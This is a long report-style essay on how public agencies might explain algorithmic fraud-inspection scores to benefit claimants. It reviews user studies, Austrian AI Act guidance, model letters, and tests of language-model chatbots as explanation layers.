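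A case worker or advice charity could connect the two kinds of challenge. One household can't tell whether its duplicate entry came from a clerk's mistake or a software fault, but an adviser who finds the same duplicate in twenty files can have each one corrected and then ask the agency to check everyone else's files.

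## What non-experts understand from an explanation

Advisers can compare files only if people bring in their letters. Someone in each household first has to understand the letter well enough to suspect that something is wrong.

### How to test understanding

People can feel informed without being able to do anything with the information, so a test of understanding should give them something to do. Four tasks cover most of what the recipient of a letter about a score needs. For the invented household, they could look like this:

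| Task | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall the reasons | Which facts led to the inspection? | The income changes, the housing supplement and the recent move |
| Predict another case | Would the agency inspect a household with the same income changes and supplement that had not moved? | No |
| Spot an error | One of the three income changes was only a corrected payslip. Does that matter? | Yes, because the household would have stayed below the threshold |
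| Know what to do next | What should the household do about the payslip? | Send it to the agency before the deadline |

Someone who can list the three facts but gets the third question wrong remembers the letter but can't use it. The questions don't cover whether she trusts the agency or considers the inspection fair, because those opinions could change without her understanding changing.

Education researchers often define understanding more broadly. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, used a framework in which people who understand a subject can explain it, interpret it, apply it, see it from different perspectives, empathise with other people's values and reflect on their own beliefs. This definition covers reactions that a quiz would miss, such as one job-seeker's complaint that a score ignores why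 somebody lost a job. But someone could make that complaint without knowing whether they can appeal, so the narrower tasks are a better test of a letter that sets a deadline.

### Experiments with a score for job-seekers

The 2023 experiment used the Austrian system for sorting unemployed people into three groups. A private company developed it for the country's employment service, which never put it into regular use. The system used logistic regression to estimate a person's chance of finding work from facts such as age, education and nationality, and a counsellor could change the result.

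Thirty people saw a flowchart of how the system would treat Hannah, a fictional job-seeker. Ten read comments on the chart, ten heard a researcher talk them through it, and ten clicked on parts of it for more information. They then discussed other cases and explained in their own words how the system would handle one of them. Those who had read the comments had the most trouble. Participants with less education forgot more and could not always apply what they had learned. The groups were small and differed in background. Participants also could not look back at the explanation during the tasks, as people can with a letter, so forgetting may matter less outside the experiment.

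In a later study, participants could keep the explanations in front of them. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Better Together?*, gave 43 people without technical knowledge access to 36 printed sheets, each with a question about the Austrian system and a short answer. Twelve people worked alone and 31 worked in eight groups. They answered four questions about Harald, another fictional job-seeker: whether he could change his data, which group the system would put him in, what support he would get, and whether he could appeal. Averaging the individual results listed in the paper gives:

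| Participants | Number of people | Average correct answers out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 12 | 3.2 |
| Working in groups | 31 | 2.2 |
| The two groups of job-seekers (included above) | 8 | 1.5 |

Two questions had two possible answers and two had three, so guessing every time would get about 1.7 right on average. The job-seekers, whom such a system would score, did no better, although the sheets contained all the answers. Eight people are too few to show how job-seekers in general would do, and some of them gave up. One said she was too stupid for the task. Another compared the sheets to letters from a court: "I understand every single word, but I don't understand the context."

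The results don't prove that people understand more when they work alone. The 12 people who worked alone had 20 minutes for the questions instead of 15, and 11 of them had been to university, compared with about half of the others. One group of five colleagues from employment services also answered every question correctly.

The researchers had also simplified some of the sheets. The basic sheet showed roughly how much each fact counted, while a more detailed one gave the exact weights. Four people with university degrees got stuck because they could not see why the two differed, and none of the eight groups calculated Harald's exact score.

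### Feeling informed, trust and fairness

The participants also rated their own understanding from 1 to 5 before and after using the sheets. Twenty gave the same rating both times, 12 rated themselves higher afterwards and 11 lower. In the second rating, four people who gave themselves a 4 had answered only one question correctly, while three who gave themselves a 2 had answered three. Schmude and colleagues think that people judge their understanding against how much they now realize there is to learn, so a good explanation can lower the rating. An agency that asks claimants whether its letter was clear will therefore learn little about whether they can use it.

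Confidence is no better as a measure of understanding. In *Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024), 24 people questioned a researcher about either the job-seeker system or a health wristband for older people, then voted on whether to adopt it. Nine became more confident in their decision, but only four said they understood the system better, and six said they understood it less well. One participant who claimed a good understanding at the start attributed it to watching programmes about AI at night. The study didn't test what people had understood, so it can't show whether their extra confidence was justified.

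Even an empty explanation can satisfy people. In 1978, the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues reported an experiment in which someone asked people at a photocopier to let her go first. When she had five pages to copy, 60% agreed without being given a reason, 94% agreed when she said she was in a rush, and 93% agreed when she said only that she had to make copies, which explained nothing. When she had 20 pages, the empty reason didn't help, as 24% agreed with or without it, while 42% agreed when she said she was in a rush.

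In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues ran a similar test with a nutrition app in a laboratory study of 30 people. Explanations that contained no information produced about as much trust as real ones. An inspection is a bigger burden on a household than a short wait at a photocopier, so people may read an agency's reasons more critically, though neither experiment tested this. An agency still shouldn't take a lack of complaints as evidence that its letters are informative.

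Knowledge can also go with lower trust: among 1,921 people in 20 countries, those with greater statistical literacy tended to trust algorithms less for high-stakes decisions. Perceived fairness depends heavily on whether people like the result. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment with five styles of explanation. The explanations generally improved understanding, but a favourable outcome affected perceived fairness more than the style of explanation did. A car mechanic in the 2023 Austrian experiment called a classification fair "because I was of the same opinion". If the agency judged its letters by how fair recipients thought them, letters telling people they would not be inspected would probably score highest.

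### What people ask about a score

The 24 participants in *Information That Matters* asked 388 questions. Almost half were about a system's specifications, such as its inputs, errors and limits. The rest were about how people would use it (89), why and how an organisation would introduce it (69), and the data (43). Of the 31 questions about inputs, 28 were about the job-seeker system. Participants also wanted to know how this system would affect conversations between counsellors and job-seekers, and what the employment service hoped to achieve with it.

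These numbers are a poor guide to what belongs in a letter about one case, because the participants were deciding whether anyone should use the system, and only six questions were about how it would handle a particular case. Halfway through, the researcher also gave participants a list of questions written with experts in mind, and many of the technical questions came only after that. Even after seeing the list, several people felt that they were missing something but couldn't say what. The list also confused one job-seeker, who didn't understand what it meant to "train" a system on data and assumed it meant entering the data.

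The agency therefore can't rely on the household to ask the right questions. It would do better to say in the first letter which facts it used and invite the household to check them.

### The objection that laypeople can't use explanations

According to Huang and Grote's summary, Thomas Grote and Norbert Paulo argue in *A Minimalist Account of the Right to Explanation* (2025) that interpreting an algorithmic explanation correctly requires both statistical literacy and knowledge of the field, which laypeople can't be presumed to have. Laypeople are therefore unlikely to understand the logic of a decision well enough to make real use of it. Grote and Paulo would rely more on independent institutions to establish that a model is safe, much as regulators do for medicines.

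The household's case illustrates the argument. A reader without statistical training could take a score of 0.43 as evidence of fraud. Even a statistician might not realise that the weight on the housing supplement could reflect closer checks in the past without knowing how the agency used to choose whom to inspect. The job-seekers' results with the 36 sheets also fit the argument.

One reply is that a better form of explanation would be easier to understand. Huang and Grote point out that children learn to reason about how the past could have gone differently between the ages of five and twelve, so most adults can follow a counterfactual. Examples can help too. The four graduates who got stuck on the weights had no trouble comparing two fictional job-seekers. The system gave Martin, who had only compulsory schooling and worked in cleaning, a 52% chance of employment, and Schifteh, who had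 a degree and was looking for work in IT, a 30% chance. The graduates immediately found this odd, and one noticed that Schifteh's district counted against her. In *Information That Matters*, a personnel counsellor asked what "regional labour market" meant. On hearing that it partly stood for a person's place of residence, the counsellor called it discriminatory.

Someone can understand a sentence and still miss why it matters. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected for low-skilled service jobs after personality tests. He knew his diagnosis but might not have realised that it had anything to do with the tests. Giving people more control may not solve this. In a recent experiment, letting people control how software generated counterfactuals changed how they explored them, but it didn't improve their understanding and made the task more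 demanding. "What-if" access may therefore be more useful to an adviser than to the household on its own.

The second reply is to provide advisers. Huang and Grote compare a case worker to a doctor who asks a patient with headaches about her daily life because the patient doesn't know which details are relevant. Schmude and colleagues suggest working with the charities and other organisations that already help people with money and legal problems. Advisers bring risks as well as costs, since people may defer to them. One participant in Schmude's study asked the researcher whether he would have voted for the system. In one group in *Better Together?*, a retired participant praised a social counsellor for working out the mathematical question for them. The counsellor got three of the four answers right, and the retired participant got one. Having an expert in the room is useful, but someone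 still has to check that the person being advised knows what to do.

The third reply is that the agency owes part of the explanation to the household's representatives. The agency would send the household a short letter and, if the household consents, give its adviser the weights, the error rates and an account of the past inspections. This seems to be the best answer to Grote and Paulo, whose objection is sound for some questions and weak for others. Few households could judge whether 0.9 is a fair weight, and an independent institution could do that better. But a household can see without knowing any statistics that the agency has counted a corrected payslip as an income change, and a regulator that approved the model would never see the payslip. The letter therefore has to give even a household without an adviser enough information to check the facts.

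### The Austrian guidance

Austria's social affairs ministry commissioned guidance on Article 86 of the AI Act from the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center in Vienna. In *Enlightenment 4.0*, Hospes, Müller and colleagues (2025) provide the legal theory and say that guidelines should be understandable and easily accessible to everyone. The institute also published two manuals in 2025, both titled *The right to explanation in the AI Act*, one for businesses and one for consumers and their representatives.

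The business manual's main test is whether the affected person can use the explanation to exercise her rights. The more serious the likely harm, the more she needs to be told. The explanation should avoid convoluted sentences and excessive jargon, and the consumer manual adds that a company shouldn't send pages of formulas without explaining them. Both manuals still call for a complete explanation that covers the person's own data, the weighting of the criteria, roughly how the system works, the effects of the decision, and whether a human could correct the output and did. The reply should be free and arrive within a month. The business manual also recommends that public authorities state the legal basis of their action and that people be able to hear the explanation if they prefer. Article 86 itself sets no deadline or format.

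The 36 sheets showed that it is hard to make an explanation both simple and complete, and the business manual's model letter doesn't fully manage it. The template has places for the name of the system, the type of model and whether its influence was high, medium or low. It includes instructions for complaining to a market surveillance authority, but none for correcting a mistake in the reader's data or challenging the decision. The manual gives "demographic information" and "personal data" as examples of what to enter under "input data". An agency that filled in the template with such categories would leave out the one entry the household needs to check. The institute does warn that the letters need adapting to each case.

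### Language, disability, literacy and stress

Participants in these studies had advantages many claimants lack. They had agreed to take part and had no money to lose. The interviews for *Information That Matters* were in German, so the results don't cover people who have to read an official letter in a language they barely know. Even so, some participants mentioned the pressure of the situation when they could not say what information they were missing.

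About a quarter of adults in the countries covered by the OECD's 2023 Survey of Adult Skills had low literacy, meaning that they could at best understand short texts and simple lists. They may miss a deadline that appears in the fourth paragraph of a letter. Worry about money may also make reading harder. In 2013, Anandi Mani and colleagues reported that poorer shoppers did worse on reasoning tests after thinking about an expensive car repair, while richer shoppers did not. Attempts to replicate research of this kind have had mixed results, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but there is little harm in assuming that someone whose income is at risk will read less carefully than a paid volunteer.

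Disability affects which form of explanation works. A blind claimant's screen reader can't interpret a chart sent as an image, and a deaf claimant can't ask questions if the agency only takes them by telephone. Someone with a learning disability may need short sentences with pictures. In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 can require a public body to provide information in an accessible format as a reasonable adjustment. The agency should offer accessible versions in its first letter, and the deadline should restart when the person receives a version they can read.

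### Two letters to the household

Suppose the agency's formula falls under Article 86, and the agency answers the household by filling in most of the Austrian template:

> We have selected your file for review. An AI system strongly influenced this selection. It used logistic regression to classify your risk based on data about your income, benefits and residence. Income data carried the most weight. A member of staff will conduct the review, which may affect your entitlement. You have the right to complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85 of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689.

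Every sentence is true, but the household would fail most of the four tasks. It can't tell what about its income mattered, so it has no reason to look for the corrected payslip. It also can't tell whether its payments will stop, and the authority named in the last sentence is the wrong place to send a payslip.

A better letter would still fit on one page. The right-hand column shows what each part is for.

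| The letter | The need it answers |
|---|---|
| "We are going to check whether your benefit payments are correct. Your payments will continue during the check." | Knowing what happens now |
| "We have no evidence of a mistake in your file. About 57 of every 100 households with your score have no mistakes." | Knowing what the score means |
| "Our computer chose your file because our records show three income changes this year (in March, June and October), a housing supplement, and a move in September." | Recalling the reasons and spotting an error |
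| "The income changes counted most and the move least. Without any one of these three facts, we would not have chosen your file." | Predicting another case |
| "Is one of them wrong? For example, did your employer only correct a payslip? Send us proof by 15 January. We will calculate your score again and cancel the check if it is now low enough." | Spotting an error and knowing what to do next |
| "Nobody read your file before the computer chose it. Our inspector, Maria Lang, will read it and decide whether your payments are correct." | Knowing who decides |
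| "If she changes your benefit, we will send you the reasons and tell you how to appeal." | Knowing what to do later |
| "Call us or visit our office if you would like us to explain this letter, or if you need it in another language or format. The advice centre on Station Road is free and can ask us for the technical details." | Getting help |

This letter doesn't explain why the supplement counts at all. The advice centre would have to find that out from the technical details. The letter also invites corrections, which has little point unless the agency is willing to cancel an inspection when the data were wrong.

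The comparison suggests the following criteria for a letter about a score:

1. It gives the person's own data, with dates, so that she can compare them with her papers.
2. It says which of those facts made a difference.
3. It says what the score does not prove, and how often people with that score have done nothing wrong.
4. It says what a computer did, what an official did or will do, and what happens to the person's money in the meantime.
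5. It says how to correct a mistake, by when and with what proof.
6. It offers help from a person, other languages and accessible formats, and gives advisers a way to get the technical details.
7. Most readers from the group that will receive it can do the four tasks with the letter in front of them.

The agency can meet every criterion except the last by careful drafting. To test the last one, it could give a draft letter to twenty claimants, including some with little schooling, and plant a mistake in the data for each to find. If most of them said the letter was clear but missed the mistake, the agency would need to rewrite it.

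## How conversational explanation works and what tests have found

Even a letter that passes such a test covers only the questions its author expected. Members of the household might also want to know whether the agency would have left them alone if they had moved a few months later, or whether having only one parent at home matters. A conversational explanation layer, which is a dialogue system added to a decision system, would let them ask these questions.

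One argument for dialogue is that people want to know different things. The participants in *Information That Matters* asked far more questions than a one-page letter could answer. Another argument is that people normally explain things to each other by talking. In a 2019 review of research in philosophy and psychology, the computer scientist Tim Miller described explanation as a social exchange in which the speaker takes account of what the listener already believes. A listener who misunderstands can say so, and the speaker can try again. A clerk can explain a score this way, but few agencies could provide a clerk for every letter they send.

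Developers have built such layers in three ways, which differ mainly in how much they leave to the language model.

### Rewording the file

In the simplest design, a language model puts the agency's own material into plain words:

1. The agency's software collects the facts of the case, the score, the threshold and perhaps a SHAP attribution.
2. It puts them into a prompt with instructions about length and style.
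3. The language model writes an explanation.
4. If the person replies, the software adds her reply to the prompt and the model writes again.

This procedure doesn't recalculate the score. If the household asks about something the file doesn't cover, the model can easily generate a plausible reason that has no basis in the file.

A language model can make false statements even when the file contains the answer. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models reword SHAP attributions for people with unfavourable predictions about credit, work or education, using 100 people from each of four datasets. The models made plausible but false statements, which certain values in a person's data tended to trigger. Those values were more common in some social groups, so those groups got less accurate explanations.

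The researchers also varied whether the prompt disclosed facts such as sex, age or race, which the predictive models hadn't used. When it did, the language models explained less to some groups that have historically faced discrimination, or described them more negatively. Withholding these facts mostly removed that problem, and using a more faithful language model removed the differences in accuracy, but neither remedy fixed both problems. An agency would therefore need to audit the wording of the explanations separately, even if it had already found its scoring model fair.

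Software can catch some of the errors. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a program that extracts each input's rank, direction and value from the finished text, compares them with the original SHAP output, and has the language model correct any mismatch. This would catch a statement in the letter that the household's housing supplement had lowered its score, when it had in fact raised it. It would probably miss a claim that the supplement counts "because people on low incomes make more mistakes", since the SHAP output contains nothing to compare that claim with.

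A reworded reason can also be true and still mislead. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, asked 20 language models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to explain refusals under seven sets of rules, three of them from American food aid, public housing and student aid. In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the limit and owned a suitable home, either of which was enough for a refusal. A small model, Gemma-4-12B, correctly cited the assets but didn't mention the home, so a family that brought its assets under the limit and reapplied would be refused again.

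Arunkumar V tested whether changing the facts an explanation cites could reverse the decision. For refusals with several reasons, the leading commercial models passed in 92–99% of cases, while the weakest model passed in only 23%. But when a refusal had four or more independent reasons, six of the nine models that were either commercial or running with extended reasoning passed less than 80% of the time. These figures are weak evidence of how often real applicants would get bad explanations, because the study drew its cases from possible combinations of facts, not from agency files. The test is also lenient, since an explanation that listed every changeable fact in the file would pass.

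The usual check on such explanations, in which a language model judges whether the stated reasons are correct, missed the failure and accepted nearly all of them. A strong model did much better when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. Telling the models to list every rule behind the refusal also helped.

The same omission would hurt a family contesting a refusal. If the family proved that the agency had overvalued its assets, it would still be refused because of the home. The invented household doesn't have this problem, because correcting any one of its three facts would bring its score below the threshold.

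### Calling the scoring model

A second design leaves the calculations to ordinary software. An early example is TalkToModel, which Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, built for any model that classifies rows of data:

1. A language model translates the question into a command in a small formal language, with operations such as "change", "predict" and "explain".
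2. A separate program runs the command on the scoring model or an explanation method.
3. The program puts the result into a prewritten sentence.
4. The system keeps earlier commands, so that a follow-up question such as "And if they were older?" makes sense.

Suppose the household asks, "What if I had not moved?" The language model translates this into a command to change C from 1 to 0 and predict again. The program recalculates p as about 0.29, which is below the threshold, so the reply is that the agency would not have inspected the household.

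Because the sentence is prewritten, the language model can't invent a reason, but it can still mistranslate the question. If it translated "moved" as a change in the housing supplement, the program would set B to 0 and return 0.23, which is correct for that change but doesn't answer the question asked. TalkToModel's replies repeat the condition they apply to, so an attentive reader may notice the mistake. In tests on three datasets, its best version produced exactly the intended command for 64%, 66% and 77% of questions. That version used a small language model that is now very old, and a current one would probably do much better.

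"Was it because I am a single parent?" is harder to answer. The formula has no input for family type, so the system could truthfully reply that the agency didn't use it. But a trait the formula leaves out can still be related to the facts it includes. Suppose 80% of single parents get the housing supplement, compared with 45% of other households, and the other two facts are equally common among supplement recipients in both groups. The agency would then inspect single parents about 1.8 times as often as other households (0.80 / 0.45).

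Nobody could work this out from the formula alone, because it requires results for all claimants, such as those in the internal study in which France's family-benefits office found single parents over-represented among its highest scores. Even those results wouldn't establish whether this household would have avoided inspection with two parents, because a second adult might have changed its income and its right to the supplement. A good reply would say that the formula doesn't use family type, give the inspection rates for single-parent and two-parent households if the agency has them, and admit that the rest is unknown.

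A language model might not include such an admission unprompted. The City of Amsterdam and its research partners tested more than 30 models for government use in Dutch. They scored factuality (whether a model's answers are correct) separately from honesty (whether its answers acknowledge gaps in its knowledge). *From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026) reports that models with high factuality scores did not necessarily have high honesty scores. An agency that chose its chatbot for accuracy could therefore get one that answers the single parent too confidently.

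Newer systems often use a language model to write the reply as well as translate the question. This makes the conversation more natural, but the model can again add reasons of its own. For example, it might correctly report the 0.29 but then add that people who move tend to forget to report changes, which no calculation has shown.

Many of the household's questions also have nothing to do with the scoring model:

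| Question | What a reliable answer requires |
|---|---|
| What if we had not moved? | The formula and the threshold |
| Which three income changes did you count? | The household's records |
| Was it because I am a single parent? | The formula, and results for all claimants |
| Did anyone read our file before choosing us? | A log of what officials did |
| Will our payments stop during the inspection? | The agency's rules |

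A system that can run only the formula should pass the other questions to another source or a member of staff.

### Putting explicit rules behind the conversation

Questions about payments and deadlines suit a third design, in which a rule engine controls the conversation and a language model only interprets what the person types. Chalkidis, Hershcovich and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment*, built a prototype in Denmark. People first turn a law or guideline into a graph of the steps that the rules allow, require or forbid. The conversation then runs as follows:

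1. The engine works out which questions are open and chooses the next one.
2. The person clicks on an option or answers in her own words.
3. The language model converts her words into an answer of the permitted type, such as yes, no or a date.
4. The software checks the type and displays the interpretation. If the model has inferred answers to other questions from the same sentence, the software asks her to confirm them.
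5. The engine applies the rules and repeats the process until it reaches a conclusion.

The working example uses a Danish guideline on what to do after close contact with someone who has Covid-19. When asked whether he lives with the infected person, a user replies, "No way, it is my neighbor", and the system records "No".

The language model can't add a rule or skip a required step, but it can get a fact wrong. If the household wrote that "the hours changed again in October", the model might record an income change even though the pay had stayed the same. The engine would accept the "yes" because it is a permitted answer, and would then apply the correct rule to incorrect information. The model doesn't return a confidence score that could trigger a warning. The person can edit the answer, but only if she notices the mistake.

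Chalkidis and colleagues are also modelling a 21-page guideline on grants for students with disabilities. According to page 14, if an applicant neither sends the extra information the agency requests nor asks for more time, the agency decides based on what it has. That often means a refusal. A chatbot that followed the rules could warn her when the response period starts, which would be more useful than explaining the refusal afterwards.

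The prototype cannot yet explain how a series of steps led to a result, though this function is planned. A rule engine for inspections could show the household whether its payments may stop, but it would need a connection to the scoring model to show how much the move had added to its score. The prototype has not yet been evaluated, so "accurate" in the paper's title describes an aim. The researchers plan to write artificial cases, have case workers check them, and then test whether the system interprets people correctly and reaches the right legal outcome.

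### Dialogue against dashboards and written answers

Researchers have tested the second design more thoroughly. In the TalkToModel study, 45 health workers and 13 people with training in machine learning answered questions about a model that predicted diabetes. Each person used the TalkToModel chatbot for some questions and a dashboard of charts and menus for others. The health workers gave an answer to 86% of the questions with the chatbot and 75% with the dashboard. Of those answers, 92% were right with the chatbot and 66% with the dashboard. The typical answer took 76 seconds with the chatbot and 159 seconds with the dashboard.

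These are large differences, but the task suited a chatbot. For example, one question was whether glucose mattered more than age in the prediction for patient 49, and a participant could type that in almost word for word. The study shows that a chatbot makes it easier to look something up, but not that people would think of the right question themselves. The household has to do that if nobody has told it that a corrected payslip might count as an income change.

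In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) asked 306 people to judge whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants first decided alone, then saw an AI system's advice and could change their minds. The AI was right 70% of the time. One group got only the advice, while the other four could also explore explanations of it, including SHAP attributions and counterfactuals. Of these four groups, one used a dashboard, one used a scripted chatbot with buttons, one used a version of that chatbot that referred to the user's own reasons, and one used a chatbot powered by the language model GPT-4.

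| Group | Final decisions correct | Agreed with the AI | Kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62% | 74% | 57% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 29% | 34 minutes |
| Scripted chatbot | 67% | 89% | 23% | 52 minutes |
| Scripted chatbot using the person's reasons | 64% | 85% | 26% | 45 minutes |
| Language-model chatbot | 63% | 89% | 11% | 62 minutes |

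According to the paper's abstract, the conversational interface brought better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard, but neither difference was statistically significant. People who used the dashboard or a scripted chatbot did find the AI more understandable and predictable than people who got only the advice. The accuracy of people's final decisions didn't differ significantly between groups, although those with the language-model chatbot spent almost three times as long on the study as those who got only the advice.

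More worryingly, the fourth column shows that all four kinds of explanation made people much more likely to abandon a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. This overreliance was worst with the language model, whose users did significantly worse than those with the dashboard. He and colleagues suspect that fluent conversation gives people an illusion of understanding. They added the language-model group after registering their plans for the study, so its results need confirming.

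That group also scored lowest on what the paper calls objective understanding. This measure is weaker than its name suggests, because the researchers compared the AI's SHAP ranking with the three facts that participants said had most influenced their own decision. A participant who understood that the AI relied on an applicant's credit history, but thought income more important, would have scored badly.

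The participants were also acting as loan officers, with no loan of their own at stake. An applicant who has just been refused a loan wants the decision to be wrong, so she may question the explanation more closely. Or she may find a fluent explanation so convincing that she doesn't appeal. The experiment can't show which is more likely. Its results apply more directly to an official who uses a chatbot while reviewing the household's file.

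A smaller trial also found no advantage for dialogue. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, gave 42 people a model for predicting bicycle rentals that was deliberately trained on poor data. Some could question an assistant powered by a language model, while the others had a fixed page of written questions and answers. Both groups learned to correct some of the model's errors and made more accurate predictions than it did. The two groups performed about equally well, including at identifying where the model went wrong. They did this correctly on about a third of the questions. Many participants made little use of the help.

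The trial had only 42 participants, so it could have missed a moderate benefit, and Kruschel and colleagues present it as preparation for a larger study. Still, its results give agencies a reason to try a page of common questions and answers first, since it is cheaper than a chatbot. Staff can also check the whole page before anyone reads it, which they can't do with every reply a chatbot might write.

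### Helping people notice what they can't conclude

A chatbot may be more useful for correcting wrong conclusions. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) first interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about an applicant for a higher credit-card limit. The participants usually read the explanations correctly, but when an explanation didn't cover something they wanted to know, they made up a way to work it out. For example, seven assumed that the facts in a counterfactual were the ones that mattered most. The household could make the same mistake if a letter mentioned only its move, which had the smallest weight.

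Ordinary dialogue often failed to correct such ideas. The first version of the chatbot answered a question with a more suitable explanation but didn't say why the earlier one couldn't answer it, so people kept their first interpretation. The improved version checks each question against a list of what the current explanation can and can't show. If the current explanation can't answer the question, the chatbot says so, explains why, and then offers one that can.

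Xuan and colleagues tested this on 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI. Some saw a SHAP chart, and others saw curves showing how the score would change as one fact varied. One group at each chart had no chatbot, one had a chatbot that only explained the chart's limits, and one had the full version. Participants with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each of two applicants. Everyone then answered questions about new applicants without it. For six of the ten questions, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation":

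| Help received beforehand | Limits recognised, SHAP chart | Limits recognised, curves |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 29% | 16% |
| Chatbot that explains the limits | 50% | 34% |
| Chatbot that also supplies a suitable explanation | 66% | 61% |

People with the full version also did better on the questions the charts could answer, so they weren't simply choosing "cannot tell" more often. This is the strongest result in favour of dialogue among these trials, and it came from people much like those who receive official letters. But the larger trial left out the ordinary chatbot, so the finding that ordinary dialogue doesn't help is based on nine interviews. Participants also had to ask ten questions, while a worried claimant might stop after one.

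The method fits the question about single parents well. The chatbot would first say that single parents could still have a different chance of inspection even though the formula doesn't use family type, and then give the inspection rates for both groups. Someone at the agency would have to supply those rates and list the wrong conclusions people are likely to draw.

Links to evidence may also help people catch a chatbot's mistakes. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with a language model's answers. Supporting details made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while clickable sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. The questions weren't about official decisions, but an agency could apply the idea by linking "three income changes" to the three entries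 in the household's file. The household could then see if one of them was a corrected payslip.

### Ratings of tax-refund explanations

Only one of these user studies concerned a government decision, and it didn't involve dialogue. In *Selecting the Right LLM for eGov Explanations*, Limonad, Fournier and colleagues (2025) asked 128 people to rate explanations that four language models had written about three invented tax-refund cases. In one, the applicant had left out her income statements for March and June. In another, an old $100 debt affected the refund, and in the third, the application was taking a long time. Each person rated two explanations on a seven-point scale, comparing each with the researchers' correct version.

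Average ratings for fidelity, meaning how sound and complete an explanation seemed, ranged from 4.0 to 5.0, and those for how easy it was to interpret ranged from 4.2 to 4.5. The best three models, which included GPT-4o, scored about the same, and all four tested are now out of date. The more important finding is that people who trusted language models more gave higher ratings. Trust had a much larger effect (0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1) than curiosity about the explanation (0.02), and digital skills made no significant difference. An agency that chose a chatbot by such ratings would be measuring its users' attitude to AI as well as the quality of the text.

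The respondents also had an advantage over claimants because they could compare each explanation with a correct one. More than three-quarters had a graduate education. The instructions prohibited the language models from mentioning what the applicant had to do, so the study can't show whether an applicant with missing income statements would know how to fix the problem.

### What public bodies have put into use

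Public bodies already use chatbots, but mostly for general information. The Swedish Tax Agency's chatbot, Skatti, helps people with tax enquiries. New York City's MyCity chatbot gave illegal advice in several areas of regulation, according to *CIVI* (2026), which introduces a test of how well AI systems answer questions about government information. Such chatbots don't explain decisions about the people who use them. Amsterdam has a chat assistant for its staff. Danish authorities manage cases with the kind of rule engine behind the Covid-19 prototype, but without the conversational part.

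None of these is a conversational explanation layer, and none of the studies above describes a public body that has offered one to people affected by its individual decisions. An agency may have built one without publishing an evaluation. The published trials used invented applicants, old datasets or bicycle rentals, and no participant could lose a benefit by believing a wrong answer.

An agency could fill part of this gap before launching a chatbot by extending the planted-error test of its letters. Two groups of volunteers who receive benefits would get the same letter, but only one group would have the chatbot. The agency should count how many people in each group find the error and send in the proof on time, and how many give up because the chatbot told them the decision was right.

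## Whether a conversation can fulfil the duty to explain

Suppose the agency's website has a chatbot that can read the household's file and run the formula. The agency might then shorten its letter to two sentences: a computer has chosen the file for inspection, and the chatbot will explain why. To defend this, the agency could argue as follows:

1. Its duty is to make certain content intelligible to this particular person.
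2. Dialogue does that better than a fixed letter.
3. The chatbot's answers are faithful to the decision and complete.
4. People can keep a record of the answers and rely on them.
5. A conversation can therefore fulfil the duty.

### The "Scrutable State" proposal

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, the American legal scholar Caputo (2026) makes a detailed case for letting language models explain official decisions. He thinks government needs expertise to handle complex problems, but relying on expertise makes its decisions hard for outsiders to follow. He argues that AI could make the state "scrutable", so that courts, legislators and the public could understand what it does.

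In benefits cases, Caputo would replace standard refusal letters with individual explanations. His sample letter tells a disability claimant that her medical evidence doesn't show that she is unable to do sedentary work. It names jobs an expert thinks she could still do and the evidence she would need to win an appeal. The same system would answer questions about deadlines and procedure, but it would not recommend whether to appeal, because that might count as practising law without a licence. Caputo expects claimants to find more of the agency's mistakes and to appeal on the points in dispute.

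Caputo would require the language model to have the case record, the criteria and the findings that led to the refusal, and the agency to measure how often the model makes things up. The explanation would have to give the actual reasons, not a justification written afterwards to discourage appeals. The agency would also keep a "Model and System Dossier" on each AI system it relies on, recording its purpose, test results, known limits and every change to it. Courts could examine this dossier as part of the administrative record. For chatbots that explain proposed regulations, he says answers should cite the record and have no binding legal force. An independent body would check samples of the explanations for balance.

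### What reasons are for

European information rights allow for explanations given in conversation. Article 86 of the AI Act, as the European Commission reproduces it, does not specify a format. Article 12 of the GDPR lets organisations give information in writing or by other means, and orally if the person asks and can prove their identity.

The older duty to give reasons is less flexible, because it isn't only for the reader's benefit. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues find four purposes for it in law: better decisions, a fair procedure, respect for people as agents, and stronger authority for the decision-maker. An official who must write down why she assigned a payslip to one month and not another has to settle on a reason before she cuts the benefit. If a chatbot composes the reason three weeks later, when the household asks, the official didn't have to settle on one before making the cut.

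Courts also distrust reasons given after a decision. In *Ermakov* (1996), the English Court of Appeal refused to let a council defend its decision about a homeless applicant by giving reasons that differed from those in its letter. A chatbot that produced new reasons on request would routinely create the same problem. An agency that cuts a benefit therefore still needs the official to write down her own reasons when she decides, even if a chatbot adds to them later.

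### The person who doesn't know what to ask

The household would do best to ask whether the agency counted a corrected payslip as an income change, but it has no reason to ask this unless someone has told it that the agency counts income changes. If it has only the two-sentence letter, it might ask the chatbot whether the agency suspects fraud, be told no, and end the conversation. Every answer would be correct, but the household would still face an inspection that its real data don't support.

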